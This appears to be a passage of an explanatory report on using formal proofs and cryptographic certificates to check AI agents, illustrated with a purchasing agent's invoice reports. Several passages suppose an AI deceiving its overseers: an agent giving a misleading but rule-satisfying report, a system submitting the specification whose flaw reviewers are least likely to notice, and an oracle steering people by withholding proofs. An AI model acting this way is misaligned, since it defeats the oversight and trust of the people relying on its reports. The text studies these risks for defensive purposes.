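Cryptographic proofs can also establish where an answer came from. Suppose the purchasing agent's network runs on a provider's computers, and the company worries that the provider will secretly substitute a cheaper network. The provider first publishes a commitment to the network's weights, a short string that in practice it can't later match to different weights. With each output, it supplies a proof that the committed network produces that output from the company's input. The company can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the network.

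Such systems turn the computation into equations between polynomials, which are expressions like x² + 3x + 1. Two different polynomials whose highest power is d agree at no more than d points, so the verifier can check an equation by comparing both sides at a single random point. If the point comes from 2^128 possibilities and the highest power is a million, a false equation has less than a one in 10^32 chance of passing. The cryptography forces the prover to fix its polynomials before it learns which point will be checked.

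Checking a proof takes little computation, but producing one takes a lot. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system zkLLM could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025, the zkPyTorch compiler took about 150 seconds to prove each token that Llama 3 produced, so a 100-token email would have needed about four hours. Proving has probably become faster since, but at those speeds a company could supply proofs for a few important outputs, not for everything its agent writes.

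These systems usually replace a network's decimal arithmetic with whole numbers to make the equations manageable, so the proof is about a slightly altered network. Language models also generate text partly at random. Unless the proof fixes the source of randomness in advance, a provider could run the network a hundred times and submit the output it liked best, with a valid proof.

### Certificates for actions

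The same cryptography can show that an action satisfies a rule. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) translates logical statements into polynomials that equal 0 when the statement is true and are positive when it is false. The statement "a equals b" becomes (a − b)². "Both A and B" becomes a sum, which is 0 only if both terms are 0, because neither can be negative. "A or B" becomes a product, which is 0 if either factor is 0.

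The ledger rule requires a report to match some ledger entry. Suppose the ledger contains two payments, 95 euros for invoice 16 and 240 euros for invoice 17. A report of i and x satisfies the rule if

((i − 16)² + (x − 95)²) × ((i − 17)² + (x − 240)²) = 0

If the agent reports invoice 17 and 240 euros, the second factor is 0, so the product is 0. If it reports 250 euros, the factors are 24,026 and 100. Their product is positive, so the agent can't produce a certificate.

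A rule may also require evidence of how a value was calculated. Gabbay's example is a table of powers in which every row must point to the row it was calculated from. A table that contains only 2² = 4 fails, even though the equation is true, because it lacks the rows for 2¹ and 2⁰ needed to calculate it.

The certificate names the rule and the action, and includes the public data, the proof system's settings and the proof. The receiving system checks the proof and rejects the action if it fails. The agent can keep other data private, such as the rest of the ledger. But the proof then shows only that some data exist that satisfy the equation, and a dishonest agent could invent a ledger that does. The public data must therefore include a commitment to the real ledger from someone other than the agent. Gabbay also says that a certificate doesn't show that the rule was wisely chosen or that the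 translation into polynomials is free of bugs. The proposal doesn't report how much time or computing power the proofs would need, and a practical implementation is still in progress.

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what happens after a proof passes its check. In the paper's scheme, an AI system returns an answer, such as a tax calculation, with a proof that it follows from signed documents under published regulations. Before anyone acts on the answer, its user records a commitment in a log that allows additions but no changes. The commitment covers the question, specification, answer, proof, checker's version and time. The user therefore can't later deny what the answer was based on, and reveals the proof only in an audit. Avni and colleagues built working versions for tax, self-driving cars and recommendations. They exclude free-form prose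 and don't try to establish whether the input documents are genuine.

Some proposals use "proof" for something weaker than a derivation of what an action can do. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, describe a signed record of past permissions and actions that an auditor can replay. Keeping the record adds only about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task in their company's prototype. An auditor can detect later tampering with the record, but would miss any action that was never recorded. Rhodes and Kang therefore let only the component whose actions the system records hold the credentials for making changes.

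### The invoice report under each kind of proof

The purchasing agent reports, "I paid invoice 17, 240 euros." The company could demand a proof that sending the report obeys a contract containing the ledger rule, a proof that the ledger supports the report, or a proof that the agreed network wrote the report. This example assumes that the ledger is accurate.

| What happened | Contract allows the report | Ledger supports the answer | Agreed network wrote the text |
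|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never paid, and the ledger has no entry | no proof | no proof | proof |
| The provider substituted a cheaper network, whose report matches the ledger | proof | proof | no proof |
| The agent paid and reported it, knowing that the goods never came | proof | proof | proof |

The last row is the misleading report that also satisfied all four of the company's rules. The harm depends on what the manager does next, outside the Airlock, and no obligation covers that action. A contract constrains the states a plan passes through, but not the plan's purpose.

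The proof from the ledger doesn't help either, because the agent chose which correct answer to give. The manager can remove that choice by asking for every paid invoice without a delivery record and requiring a proof that the list is complete. Invoice 17 would then have to appear on it.

The proof of computation doesn't rule out even the outright lie in the first row, because a network that runs exactly as agreed can output a false sentence. The proof does establish what input the network had at the time. If the committed input contains the bank's notice rejecting the payment, the provider can't later claim that the network never received it. An auditor would still have to work out whether the network interpreted the notice correctly.

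## What a person can check

Once a kernel has compared a proof with its theorem, people can leave the proof unread, but they still have to judge whether the theorem is the one they wanted. *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026), which describes AI agents translating cryptographic results into Lean, focuses human review on the statement, its hypotheses and the definitions underneath. An auditor who receives the purchasing agent with a proof of the ledger rule has four things to read:

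- the specification, which is the rule itself;
- the definitions it uses, such as what counts as a report or a confirmed entry;
- the environment model, including what the bank can send and who can write to the ledger;
- the list of assumptions that the proof relies on without proving them.

Lean can produce much of the last item automatically. Its report on the main theorems of *PerMIT* lists two standard axioms and no unfinished proofs. The paper's supplement also lists ten modelling differences and the corrections to the specification that came up during the work in Lean. Readers therefore don't have to find the differences themselves, but they still have to decide whether any of them matter.

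The definitions can take up most of the reading, since a one-line theorem may rest on thousands of lines of them. Software also has trouble catching mistakes in definitions, because a definition can't be false. In the quantum cryptography project, an AI system defined a protocol in which two people compute a secret key from both of their private strings. Neither had both strings, so nobody could have carried out the protocol. A human reviewer caught the mistake.

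### How much reading remains

Libnanews reports that Google DeepMind's proof about Signal's encryption has about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, resting on some 26,000 lines that people have to trust. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 130 hours to read the trusted lines, a little over three working weeks. Reading the proofs would take 32,500 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work. Dense definitions may need much slower reading. At 20 lines an hour, the trusted lines alone would take 1,300 hours, or about eight months.

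Skipping the proof saves an auditor more reading as the system grows. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites a study of seL4 and other large verified programs suggesting that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of its statement. If the statement doubles in length, the auditor has twice as much to read, while the proof becomes about four times as long. Later changes add to the work, and re-verifying seL4 after adding one new feature took its developers about a person-year. AI can take over repairing old proofs, but people have to reread the specification wherever it has changed.

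### Whether readers see what a specification allows

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults, most of whom had not worked with formal methods, to judge specifications for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. A blue robot had to reach the flag and bring it home without meeting a red one. Each participant saw 30 cases, each with a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic, which attaches time limits to operators like "always" and "eventually". For each case, the participant decided whether every plan that met the specification would win, at least one such plan could lose, or no plan could meet it.

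It can be hard to tell whether a specification requires what people intend. Suppose they want a robot to bring a flag home, but the specification only requires the robot to be at the flag at some point and at home at some point. A robot that starts at home and walks to the flag satisfies this specification without bringing the flag back.

Participants answered 45% of the cases correctly on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants usually recognised valid specifications, but more often than not, they failed to notice when a specification allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants stopped after finding one winning plan, when they needed to consider every plan. An auditor who did this with an honesty specification would find one honest way to satisfy it and overlook any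 dishonest ones.

The researchers showed the specifications as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but neither the format nor the length of the specification made a significant difference to accuracy, though all the specifications were short (17 to 49 symbols). People who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and only 13 participants counted as familiar with them. Those 13 were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

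The participants were new to the game and worked alone after a short introduction. A professional auditor would have weeks, colleagues and software, so the 45% is a poor estimate of how audits would go. It is better evidence that a formula can be exact without its consequences being obvious. Siu and colleagues also found that none of the 25 papers they reviewed that called temporal logic specifications interpretable had tested the claim on anyone but the papers' own authors.

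The earlier studies they summarise involved only people with some training. Students in a verification class interpreted the symbols of the specification language Z correctly 89% of the time, but only 63% of the time for incomplete operations. In another study, computer scientists trained in Z fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification referred to familiar things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. The reliance on everyday reasoning matters for an AI-written specification that contains a definition called "honest", because readers may assume from the name what the definition should establish. As a precaution, a reader could replace such names with neutral ones and read the specification again.

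Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how well people understand linear temporal logic. They began after a talk in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor most of the audience noticed. Over two years they surveyed three groups of students (90, 57 and 11 people) and 29 researchers. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. Researchers made errors similar to the students', and both students and researchers had the most trouble writing formulas.

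This is mildly encouraging for the proposal, in which AI can do the writing and people can do the reading. But a person can paraphrase a formula correctly without working out everything it permits. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data on sequences of events and found that participants had done better than the capture-the-flag players, but again had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match.

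An English sentence can have two meanings that need different formulas. One of Greenman and colleagues' questions asked for a translation of "If x1 is ever true at some point, x2 must always be true." Suppose x1 means that the manager has reported a fraud and x2 means that payments are blocked. Read literally, the sentence requires the company to block payments from the start if the manager ever reports a fraud. Most managers would mean that payments stop once the fraud has been reported. A manager could therefore approve the English sentence without learning which formula the agent obeys.

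### Mistakes that experts missed

Mathematicians have an advantage over the auditor of an honest agent because they can compare a formal statement with a published theorem, but they still make mistakes. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, wrote the main results of 50 papers in Lean by hand over ten months, starting with the easiest statements. They reviewed each one in depth for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and departures from the paper. They then ran three rounds of AI audits, using Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements. In another seven cases, the published theorem itself was missing an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which it is false.

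Other collections have similar problems. Browning and colleagues report that FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 statements, has had 511 corrections to statements that didn't match their originals. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examined a benchmark that researchers use to score AI provers and found 16 problems that nobody could prove as stated. Some other statements made the problem too easy by changing its goal or conditions.

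*Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested AI translations of 227 textbook statements into Lean. Lean showed that most of the human reviewers had accepted at least three unfaithful translations. A two-stage review that began with Claude Opus 5.5 missed about one in six of the errors that people had confirmed. Human and AI reviewers can therefore catch some of each other's mistakes, but their agreement doesn't establish that a statement is right.

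Succinct, a company that builds cryptographic proof systems, had to review both statements and definitions written by AI. According to Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the company had about 30 pages of cryptographic arguments that nobody had peer-reviewed. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 formalised the main theorems in Lean and wrote the proofs largely unaided. This work exposed an error in the company's paper, which claimed that one protocol had perfect privacy, meaning it leaks nothing. The protocol had only statistical privacy, which allows a negligible leak.

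Most of the human effort went into about a thousand lines of statements and definitions, which took dozens of rounds of review. Some of Claude's definitions gave a dishonest participant less information than a real attacker would have, so the theorem covered only weaker attacks. Claude also tended to swap the order of "for every" and "there is". The purchasing agent's reporting rule shows why the order matters:

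- There is a number k such that the agent reports every payment within k steps.
- For every payment, there is a number k such that the agent reports it within k steps.

Under the second version, the agent could report one payment after ten steps, the next after a thousand and the one after that after ten years. A solver can't determine which version the company wants, and the two look nearly the same in Lean.

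Dalal found most of these problems only after Claude built an audit tool that displays each English theorem beside its Lean version. Siu and colleagues found that format made no difference, but their participants saw one format at a time and had no original to compare it with. Dalal describes a single project without a control group, and the reviewers had gained practice by the time they had the tool. Still, a side-by-side display takes little work to build. Dalal also concludes that people should write the statements and definitions themselves and leave only the proofs to AI.

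*Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a program that solves optimisation problems. Claude wrote almost 18,000 lines of specifications and proofs for Verus. Some specifications came out weaker than intended because vague prompts had left Claude too much freedom. The researchers found these by reviewing the work in stages, sometimes with the help of Codex, another AI agent. They easily got Claude to fix them because they already knew the code and what they wanted to prove about it. Someone who receives a finished agent from an untrusted developer lacks this knowledge.

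### A theorem that proves less than it seems to

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) contains an example that shows what a careful reader has to look for. The team, from the company Runtime Verification, worked on a function from Plonky3, an open-source cryptographic toolkit. The function chooses how many times to halve a set of data in one round. It must respect three limits: a fixed maximum, the number of halvings left before the data reach their final size, and the number left before the next input arrives. An AI prover called Aleph proved two theorems about the function. According to the paper's plain-language summary, they show that the result never exceeds the fixed maximum or the number of halvings left before the final size.

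Both theorems are true, but they leave three gaps:

- Neither mentions the limit set by the next input.
- The theorem about the final size, as printed in Lean, covers only calls in which there is no next input. The summary leaves this restriction out.
- A function that always returned 0 would satisfy both theorems, and the data would never shrink.

Nothing in the paper suggests that the real function has any of these faults, and anyone can see from its few lines of code that it stays within the third limit. A reader who had only the summary and the kernel's result would not know that the proofs don't rule out these cases.

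Klaus and colleagues found that people designed the specifications throughout and chose which properties of outside software to assume. Aleph did help with one assumption by identifying a hypothesis that the theorem about the maximum did not need.

### Aids for the auditor

Several techniques can expose a faulty specification, but each misses some faults. Suppose an AI system proposes this version of the reporting rule: "The agent reports every routine payment within k steps." A separate file defines "routine".

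A vacuity check tests whether the rule's condition can ever hold. If the definition of "routine" requires a payment to be both above 1,000 euros and below 500, no payment is routine and the agent never has to report anything. A solver can find this contradiction immediately. But if "routine" means any payment below 500 euros, the check finds nothing wrong, and the agent can still hide every larger payment.

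In deliberate mutation, an auditor damages the program and tries the proof again. If the auditor deletes all the reporting code, the proof fails, as it should. If the auditor deletes only the code that reports payments above 500 euros, the proof still succeeds, which shows that it doesn't guarantee those payments are reported. The method finds such a gap only if someone tries the right kind of damage. Replacing the Plonky3 function's code with "return 0" would have shown that the two theorems set only upper limits.

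The auditor can also remove an invariant or assumption and check whether the proof still succeeds. An invariant is a condition that holds throughout a program's run, such as "every report has a matching entry". If the proof succeeds, it didn't need the removed part, and the auditor has one fewer line to judge. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) uses these drop tests alongside checks that proposed invariants are true. An assumption that the proof does need may still be false in the world.

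Searching for counterexamples works well against false statements. The instructions for Browning and colleagues' AI audits suggested testing special cases of definitions and trying to prove or disprove special cases of theorems. One published theorem about polynomials, for example, fails when there are no variables. A rule that is true but too weak, however, has no counterexample. The auditor has to search instead for behaviour that the rule allows but the company would object to. Software can't recognise the company's objections unless someone has written them down.

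Old bugs, like the two that DeepMind's researchers put back into Signal's code, provide ready-made tests, but they only cover kinds of fault that someone has already found. If all of the purchasing agent's past mistakes involved small payments, the flawed reporting rule would catch them all.

The company could also write its own version of the rule without looking at the AI's. A solver could then search for behaviour that satisfies one version but breaks the other, and it would immediately find an unreported payment of 900 euros. But it won't find an oversight that both versions share, for example if neither writer thought of an agent paying a supplier with vouchers.

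A second AI system could also translate the formal rule back into plain language without seeing the original request. If it writes "the agent reports routine payments promptly", the manager will probably approve. But the translation only helps if it spells out the definition, as in "the agent reports payments below 500 euros within k steps". Even a fair translation can be ambiguous, as the sentence about x1 and x2 shows, and the capture-the-flag players were no more accurate with English text than with formulas.

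### Who chooses the theorem

Tom's Hardware quotes the Signal researchers as writing that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Letting AI answer that question too carries a risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also worked on the problem of agents that approve their successors, examined this risk in a dialogue between two characters, Alice and Bob.

Alice wants to build an AI system that only answers questions. Bob objects that even a few bits of advice from an untrustworthy system could steer people towards a disaster. Alice keeps tightening the restrictions until the system can only submit proofs of theorems that people have fixed in advance. A verifier outputs 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, and is then destroyed, so nobody reads the proof. Bob agrees that this arrangement, known as a provability oracle, might be safe.

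Bob then complains that the system is useless. It could settle famous conjectures, but he doesn't see how that would protect the world from dangerous AI. In his own field, he says, most of the work is thinking up theorems, and researchers rarely know which statement they need proved. Alice suggests that the system could also propose theorems, perhaps with the outline of a safe agent. Bob replies that this would give the system a lot of room to influence how people design AI, and it could hide a trap in the outline that nobody recognises.

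Even the restricted oracle leaves the system some influence, because it can withhold proofs. If people submit 20 provable theorems, the system can choose among more than a million patterns of success and failure, and people may decide what to build next based on those results. Its response time could also convey information. People can reduce both problems by choosing all the questions beforehand and releasing the answers together at a set time.

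People could also keep the system from choosing the design by asking for the shortest program that comes with a proof that it meets the specification. If several are equally short, they would ask for the first in alphabetical order. Only one answer is then correct, so the system can't pick a program for its hidden flaws. Proving that no shorter program qualifies is much harder than proving that one program works, though interactive proofs can handle such questions in principle. The specification would also have to be very good, because the shortest program that obeys the ledger rule is probably one that never reports anything.

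Bob's complaint about usefulness is too sweeping for ordinary software. Signal's users don't want outsiders to read their messages, and experts were able to turn that into theorems, although doing so took most of the project's effort. His complaint applies much better to honesty, where researchers don't yet have such a theorem.

### Whether people can check what AI proposes

In 2022, Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that no output of a highly capable AI system is both checkable by people and powerful enough to prevent other AI systems from causing a catastrophe. He argued that a system more capable than people in some domain will consider options that people can't foresee, so they can't work out all the consequences of what it proposes. Paul Christiano replied that the claim was probably wrong and certainly overconfident. He argued that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost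 every area of research and development, and that the same should be true of AI's contributions to safety research.

Formal proof is the clearest case in Christiano's favour, since a kernel can check millions of lines that no person could have written. The evidence about specifications is mixed. Dalal found it much easier to check Claude's statements and definitions than to check every argument in the paper by hand, but still advises people to write the statements and definitions themselves. The errors in all of these projects were also apparently accidental. An AI system trying to deceive its reviewers could generate thousands of candidate definitions and submit the one whose flaw the reviewers were least likely to notice.

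Suppose the company asks an AI system to propose a specification of honesty for the purchasing agent, and the system returns a page of rules that tie reports to the ledger. Writing good rules is laborious because they have to deal with duplicate payments, reversals and late confirmations. Checking how they handle a particular case is much quicker. The auditor can try an agent that stays silent, one that reports selectively and one that invents ledger entries, and see which the rules would allow. Christiano's claim seems right here, as long as the auditor thinks of the important cases.

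Suppose the system instead proposes a rule about belief, under which the agent believes it made a payment whenever a certain signal in its network exceeds 0.9. The auditor can understand every symbol in this one-line rule, but has no published theorem or agreed definition to compare it with. Testing the rule on payments whose outcome is known doesn't establish that it is correct, because of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Yudkowsky's pessimism applies here even though the output is short and far from decisive.

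Rejecting a specification is easier than approving one, because a single bad case is enough to reject it. That makes AI more useful for criticizing specifications than for writing them. The company can write the specification itself and ask AI systems for behaviour that satisfies it but would still mislead the manager. Each reply is a concrete case that a person can judge, much as Browning and colleagues reviewed every finding of their AI audits before changing a statement. An AI system can deliberately leave out a flaw, so a lack of objections is little evidence that the specification is sound. Asking systems from several developers makes it less likely that all of them will hide the same flaw.

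## From the specification to the world

The finished system can misbehave even if people have chosen the right theorem and a kernel has accepted its proof. Every proof about software assumes something about the network, the disk, the processor or other programs. If one of these assumptions is false, readers may learn nothing from the theorem about what the system will do. Researchers have documented several ways this happens.

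### Bugs at the edge of the proof

A distributed system runs on several computers and keeps its data consistent even when some of them fail. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems of this kind, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. None was in the protocols the computers use to coordinate, although the researchers searched specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the work. Protocols are the hardest part to get right, and mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs, so the proofs had clearly helped.

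Eleven of the bugs involved the shim layer, a thin layer of code that connects the verified program to the operating system. The proofs assumed that this layer behaved in certain ways, and it didn't. Three examples from Verdi show how ordinary the mistakes were:

- The server assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request. Networks can deliver a request in pieces, and the server crashed when it tried to interpret an incomplete one.
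- The server regularly saved a copy of its data, but it erased the old copy before it had safely written the new one. A crash between the two steps lost the data.
- When the server restarted and failed to open the saved copy, it assumed that no copy existed. A temporary shortage of memory could therefore make it answer as though earlier requests had never happened.

A purchasing agent with the last bug might restart with an empty ledger and tell the manager that it had made no payments. It would still obey the ledger rule, which restricts only the payments it reports.

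Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could make a tool accept an incorrect program. The remaining two were in specifications. Fonseca and colleagues found that the faults clustered in the specifications, the shim layers and the auxiliary tools, which typically came to a few hundred lines of code. That is a tiny part of the trusted base, so developers can test it heavily. The researchers' own tests for these parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

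### Properties that nobody stated

One of the specification bugs concerned repeated requests. If a client gets no answer, it sends its request again, so a server may receive the same request twice. IronFleet's server recognised duplicates and ignored them, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this property. A payment server with the same gap could pay 240 euros twice if a client repeated its request.

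A more serious omission affected Wi-Fi. When a phone joins a network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. In 2005, researchers proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on it that leaves both of these properties intact:

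1. The phone receives the third message, installs the key and sends the fourth message.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message, so the access point sends the third one again.
3. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets its packet counter to the starting value.
4. The phone encrypts new packets with counter values that it has already used.

WPA2 encrypts a packet by combining it with a stream of bits calculated from the key and a counter. Two packets with the same key and counter value have the same stream. An attacker can cancel out the stream by combining the two encrypted packets, and can then read one packet if they know the contents of the other. The attacker never learns the key, so the theorem remains true. The proof covered the agreement on a key but not its installation, and no theorem included the rule that the phone must install each key only once. The repair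 added that rule to the software.

### Hardware outside the environment model

The developers of the seL4 microkernel publish a list of what their proofs assume. The processor and memory must work as specified, and devices that can write directly to memory must be disabled or trustworthy. The proof that seL4 keeps data confidential does not cover timing channels, through which one program can get information about another by measuring how long operations take.

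Memory chips don't always work as specified. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads the same memory cells, which disturbs the electric charge in neighbouring cells and can flip their bits. This can let the program change data that it has no permission to write. In 2015, Google researchers used Rowhammer to give an ordinary program control of a Linux computer. Linux is not a verified system, but the attack exploits the memory chips and doesn't need a bug in Linux's code, so a proof that the operating system's code is correct would not rule it out.

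A buyer who reads the published assumptions knows what to check, though the assumptions may still be false. For example, a company that wants to run its purchasing agent on seL4 can choose memory that resists Rowhammer, or keep untrusted programs off the machine.

### Applications that differ from the protocol

A proof about a protocol also shows little about an application that implements the protocol differently. It may leave out a step, use another encryption method or contain an ordinary bug. Said and colleagues (2026), in *From Specs to Apps*, studied this gap in Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web. They recorded each application's cryptographic operations and network messages while it ran. A program called SpecMon then compared the recording with a formal description of the protocol and reported any event that the description didn't permit.

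WhatsApp uses its own modified version of Signal's library and, unlike Signal, doesn't publish its source code. The comparison revealed differences between the two versions that nobody had documented. These differences aren't necessarily weaknesses, but a WhatsApp user can't rely on a proof about Signal's protocol without knowing whether they affect it. Said and colleagues therefore built a separate description of WhatsApp's version from recordings and proved that it keeps the initial secret key private and authenticates the parties. This work, including the experiments, took three person-weeks.

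Their descriptions of both applications also reproduce a known failure of post-compromise security, which is the recovery of privacy after an intrusion. Signal's key changes restore privacy within a session, which is one connection between two devices. But a separate part of the protocol creates and selects sessions, for example after a message fails to decrypt. Its rules prevent some stronger versions of post-compromise security from holding for a whole conversation, so a property of one component can fail for the product that contains it.

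Monitoring can't detect faults in parts of the program that didn't run during the recording, and it misses leaks through memory, storage or timing. Said and colleagues also assume that the application is honest but may have bugs, since a malicious one could interfere with the recording. SpecMon checks that the protocol permits each message the application sends, but not that the application sends every message it should. If monitored this way, the purchasing agent could fail to report a payment without triggering an alarm.

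### Guaranteed safe AI

These failures all involved computers and networks, which engineers can describe fairly precisely. An AI system that runs a power grid or designs medicines also affects people and physical objects. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, Tegmark and Omohundro, proposed the most developed plan for extending proofs to such systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

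- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

A world model is an environment model that must also represent uncertainty. The modeller may be able to assign an event a probability, may know only a range for it, or may have no basis for a number. In the last two cases, the proof must cover every possibility the model allows. The certificate can therefore state a limit on the probability of harm instead of claiming that harm is impossible.

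Suppose the company wants to limit how often a confirmed invoice goes unpaid. Its world model might state that the bank fails to carry out a confirmed payment with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, and that a hardware fault corrupts an entry with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. A proof has to use the worst values. If these are the only two causes, the probability that a confirmed invoice is unpaid is at most

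1/10,000 + 1/100,000 = 11/100,000

This limit holds whether or not the two causes are independent. For 1,000 invoices, the chance of at least one unpaid invoice is at most 11%. A checker can confirm the addition, but it can't confirm that the bank's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. That number has to come from the bank's records or from tests.

The framework doesn't always require a full formal proof. It ranks verifiers from those that provide no numerical guarantee up to those whose proofs a small program can check. Procedures that calculate a limit and converge to the correct value at a known rate rank in between.

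### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, gave Dalrymple a programme to develop these ideas. Dalrymple (2023) set out the beliefs behind it in *Mathematics for Safe AI*. He argued that testing can't certify powerful AI because it may find and exploit situations that people have never encountered. He also noted that fewer than 0.4% of papers at leading AI conferences mentioned mathematical proof or similar methods. His most ambitious belief was that people will eventually be able to build auditable models that "comprehensively capture the physical phenomena and social affordances that underpin human flourishing".

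Dalrymple conceded that it may be impossible to verify a fully general AI system. He proposed using such a system to help write the specification of a particular task and then to find a solution that comes with a certificate, as in proof-carrying code.

The resulting programme, Safeguarded AI, set out to build software for writing world models, specifications and proofs, and AI that could do the proof work. In 2025, ARIA invited proposals for a machine-learning laboratory to automate the proofs. The laboratory was meant to make the new software usable on problems whose proofs are too large for people to write by hand.

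In August 2026, ARIA reorganised its portfolio and moved this area of research into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. According to a note ARIA added to Dalrymple's document, the original beliefs still hold, the remit continues in full and the change affected no active funding. The note reports no technical results, so it is no evidence either way on whether anyone can build the kind of world models Dalrymple wanted.

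### Whether the world can be modelled

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes the sharpest criticism of these plans. Dickson accepts that formal verification improves software but doubts that it can provide strong guarantees against the AI threats people worry about most. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the internal design of part of the lander's computer system, but not the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk in place.

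Omohundro replied to Dickson at length, and others joined in. Much of the exchange was about what the proposals claim. Tegmark and Omohundro had originally aimed for an AGI that provably never lies. In his replies, Omohundro described a narrower aim of protecting computers, cryptography and other infrastructure from attacks by AI.

**Models of biology and people.** Dickson argues that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on the human body, perhaps over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Predicting whether a chatbot's answer will mislead people looks harder still, because its developer can't know who will read it. Even a true answer can also mislead when someone repeats it out of context.

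Omohundro answered that he had proposed having a biosafety board list the permitted sequences, not having a program decide which sequences are harmful. The synthesis machine would make only the listed sequences, so its software would only have to compare each request with the list, a comparison that is easy to specify and verify. This answers the objection for DNA machines, although the board can still approve a dangerous sequence by mistake. It doesn't help with honesty in the broad sense, because nobody can list every message that won't mislead its reader.

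Omohundro pointed out that engineers also build safe bridges without simulating every atom. They follow design rules that summarise long experience, and a proof assistant could check that a design obeys them. A critic replied that such rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. The critic thought someone who wanted it to collapse could probably find a design that obeyed every rule but still fell down. Omohundro agreed that current practice is unlikely to withstand powerful adversaries and argued that this is why engineers need better models and proofs. But a proof that a design follows the rules is only as strong as the rules, and the proposal has to guard against AI systems that search for weaknesses in them.

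A good model still needs data about initial conditions, meaning the current state of the world. Dickson cites a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, which took up 1.4 petabytes and still contained errors that people had to correct by hand. A precise prediction about a person could need far more data than anyone can collect.

Omohundro replied that a proof doesn't have to predict everything. A weight that bounces on a frictionless spring keeps the same total energy E. If the spring has stiffness k, the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. With an energy of 8 joules and a stiffness of 4 newtons per metre, this limit is 2 metres. The proof requires one measurement of the energy, but not the weight's position at any moment. Another participant doubted that such simple laws exist for minds or large neural networks, and nobody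 in the exchange offered an example.

**Physical devices.** Suppose a DNA machine comes with a valid proof that it can't make smallpox. Dickson asks how its owner could know that the proof describes this particular machine, which might have manufacturing defects or hidden circuits. Inspecting every part might require taking the machine apart. Chatbot users can check even less, since they can't see which program is running at the other end.

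Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its own cryptographic keys, so it can no longer authorise anything. This makes an attack harder, but the sensors that detect tampering are physical devices too, and any proof about them depends on assumptions about what attackers can do. Omohundro accepted that nobody can prevent every physical failure. He wrote that the goal should be to put reliable limits on how likely failures are and how much damage they do.

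Dickson doubts that a mere limit on probability would satisfy anyone. A machine that makes a dangerous virus 1% of the time is hardly safe, and he suspects that proving even a weak limit would take nearly as detailed a simulation as proving a strong one. His argument is persuasive for rare catastrophes but much weaker for unpaid invoices, because a company can count past failures and survive a few more.

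One participant offered ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about possible collisions, as evidence that people already verify physical systems. Researchers published proofs about it in 2015. Another participant pointed out that the proofs assume aircraft respond correctly to the advice and have no mechanical faults. Both points are fair, since the proofs concern moving aircraft but apply only to aircraft that behave as the environment model requires.

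*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) takes a milder position than its title suggests. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but thinks many papers substantially overclaim.

### Which objections apply to narrow digital properties

The ledger rule avoids most of these difficulties. It involves no biology and doesn't require predicting what the manager will do. The initial conditions are also simple, because the developer can start the agent with an empty ledger. Dickson's objections about models and data don't apply to this rule, but they do apply to any rule that forbids misleading the manager.

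Part of the objection about devices remains, because the company needs to know that the verified program is the one running. Some processors support remote attestation, in which the chip signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded. A customer can check this statement against the verified version without visiting the data centre. The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the hardware can still fail as it runs.

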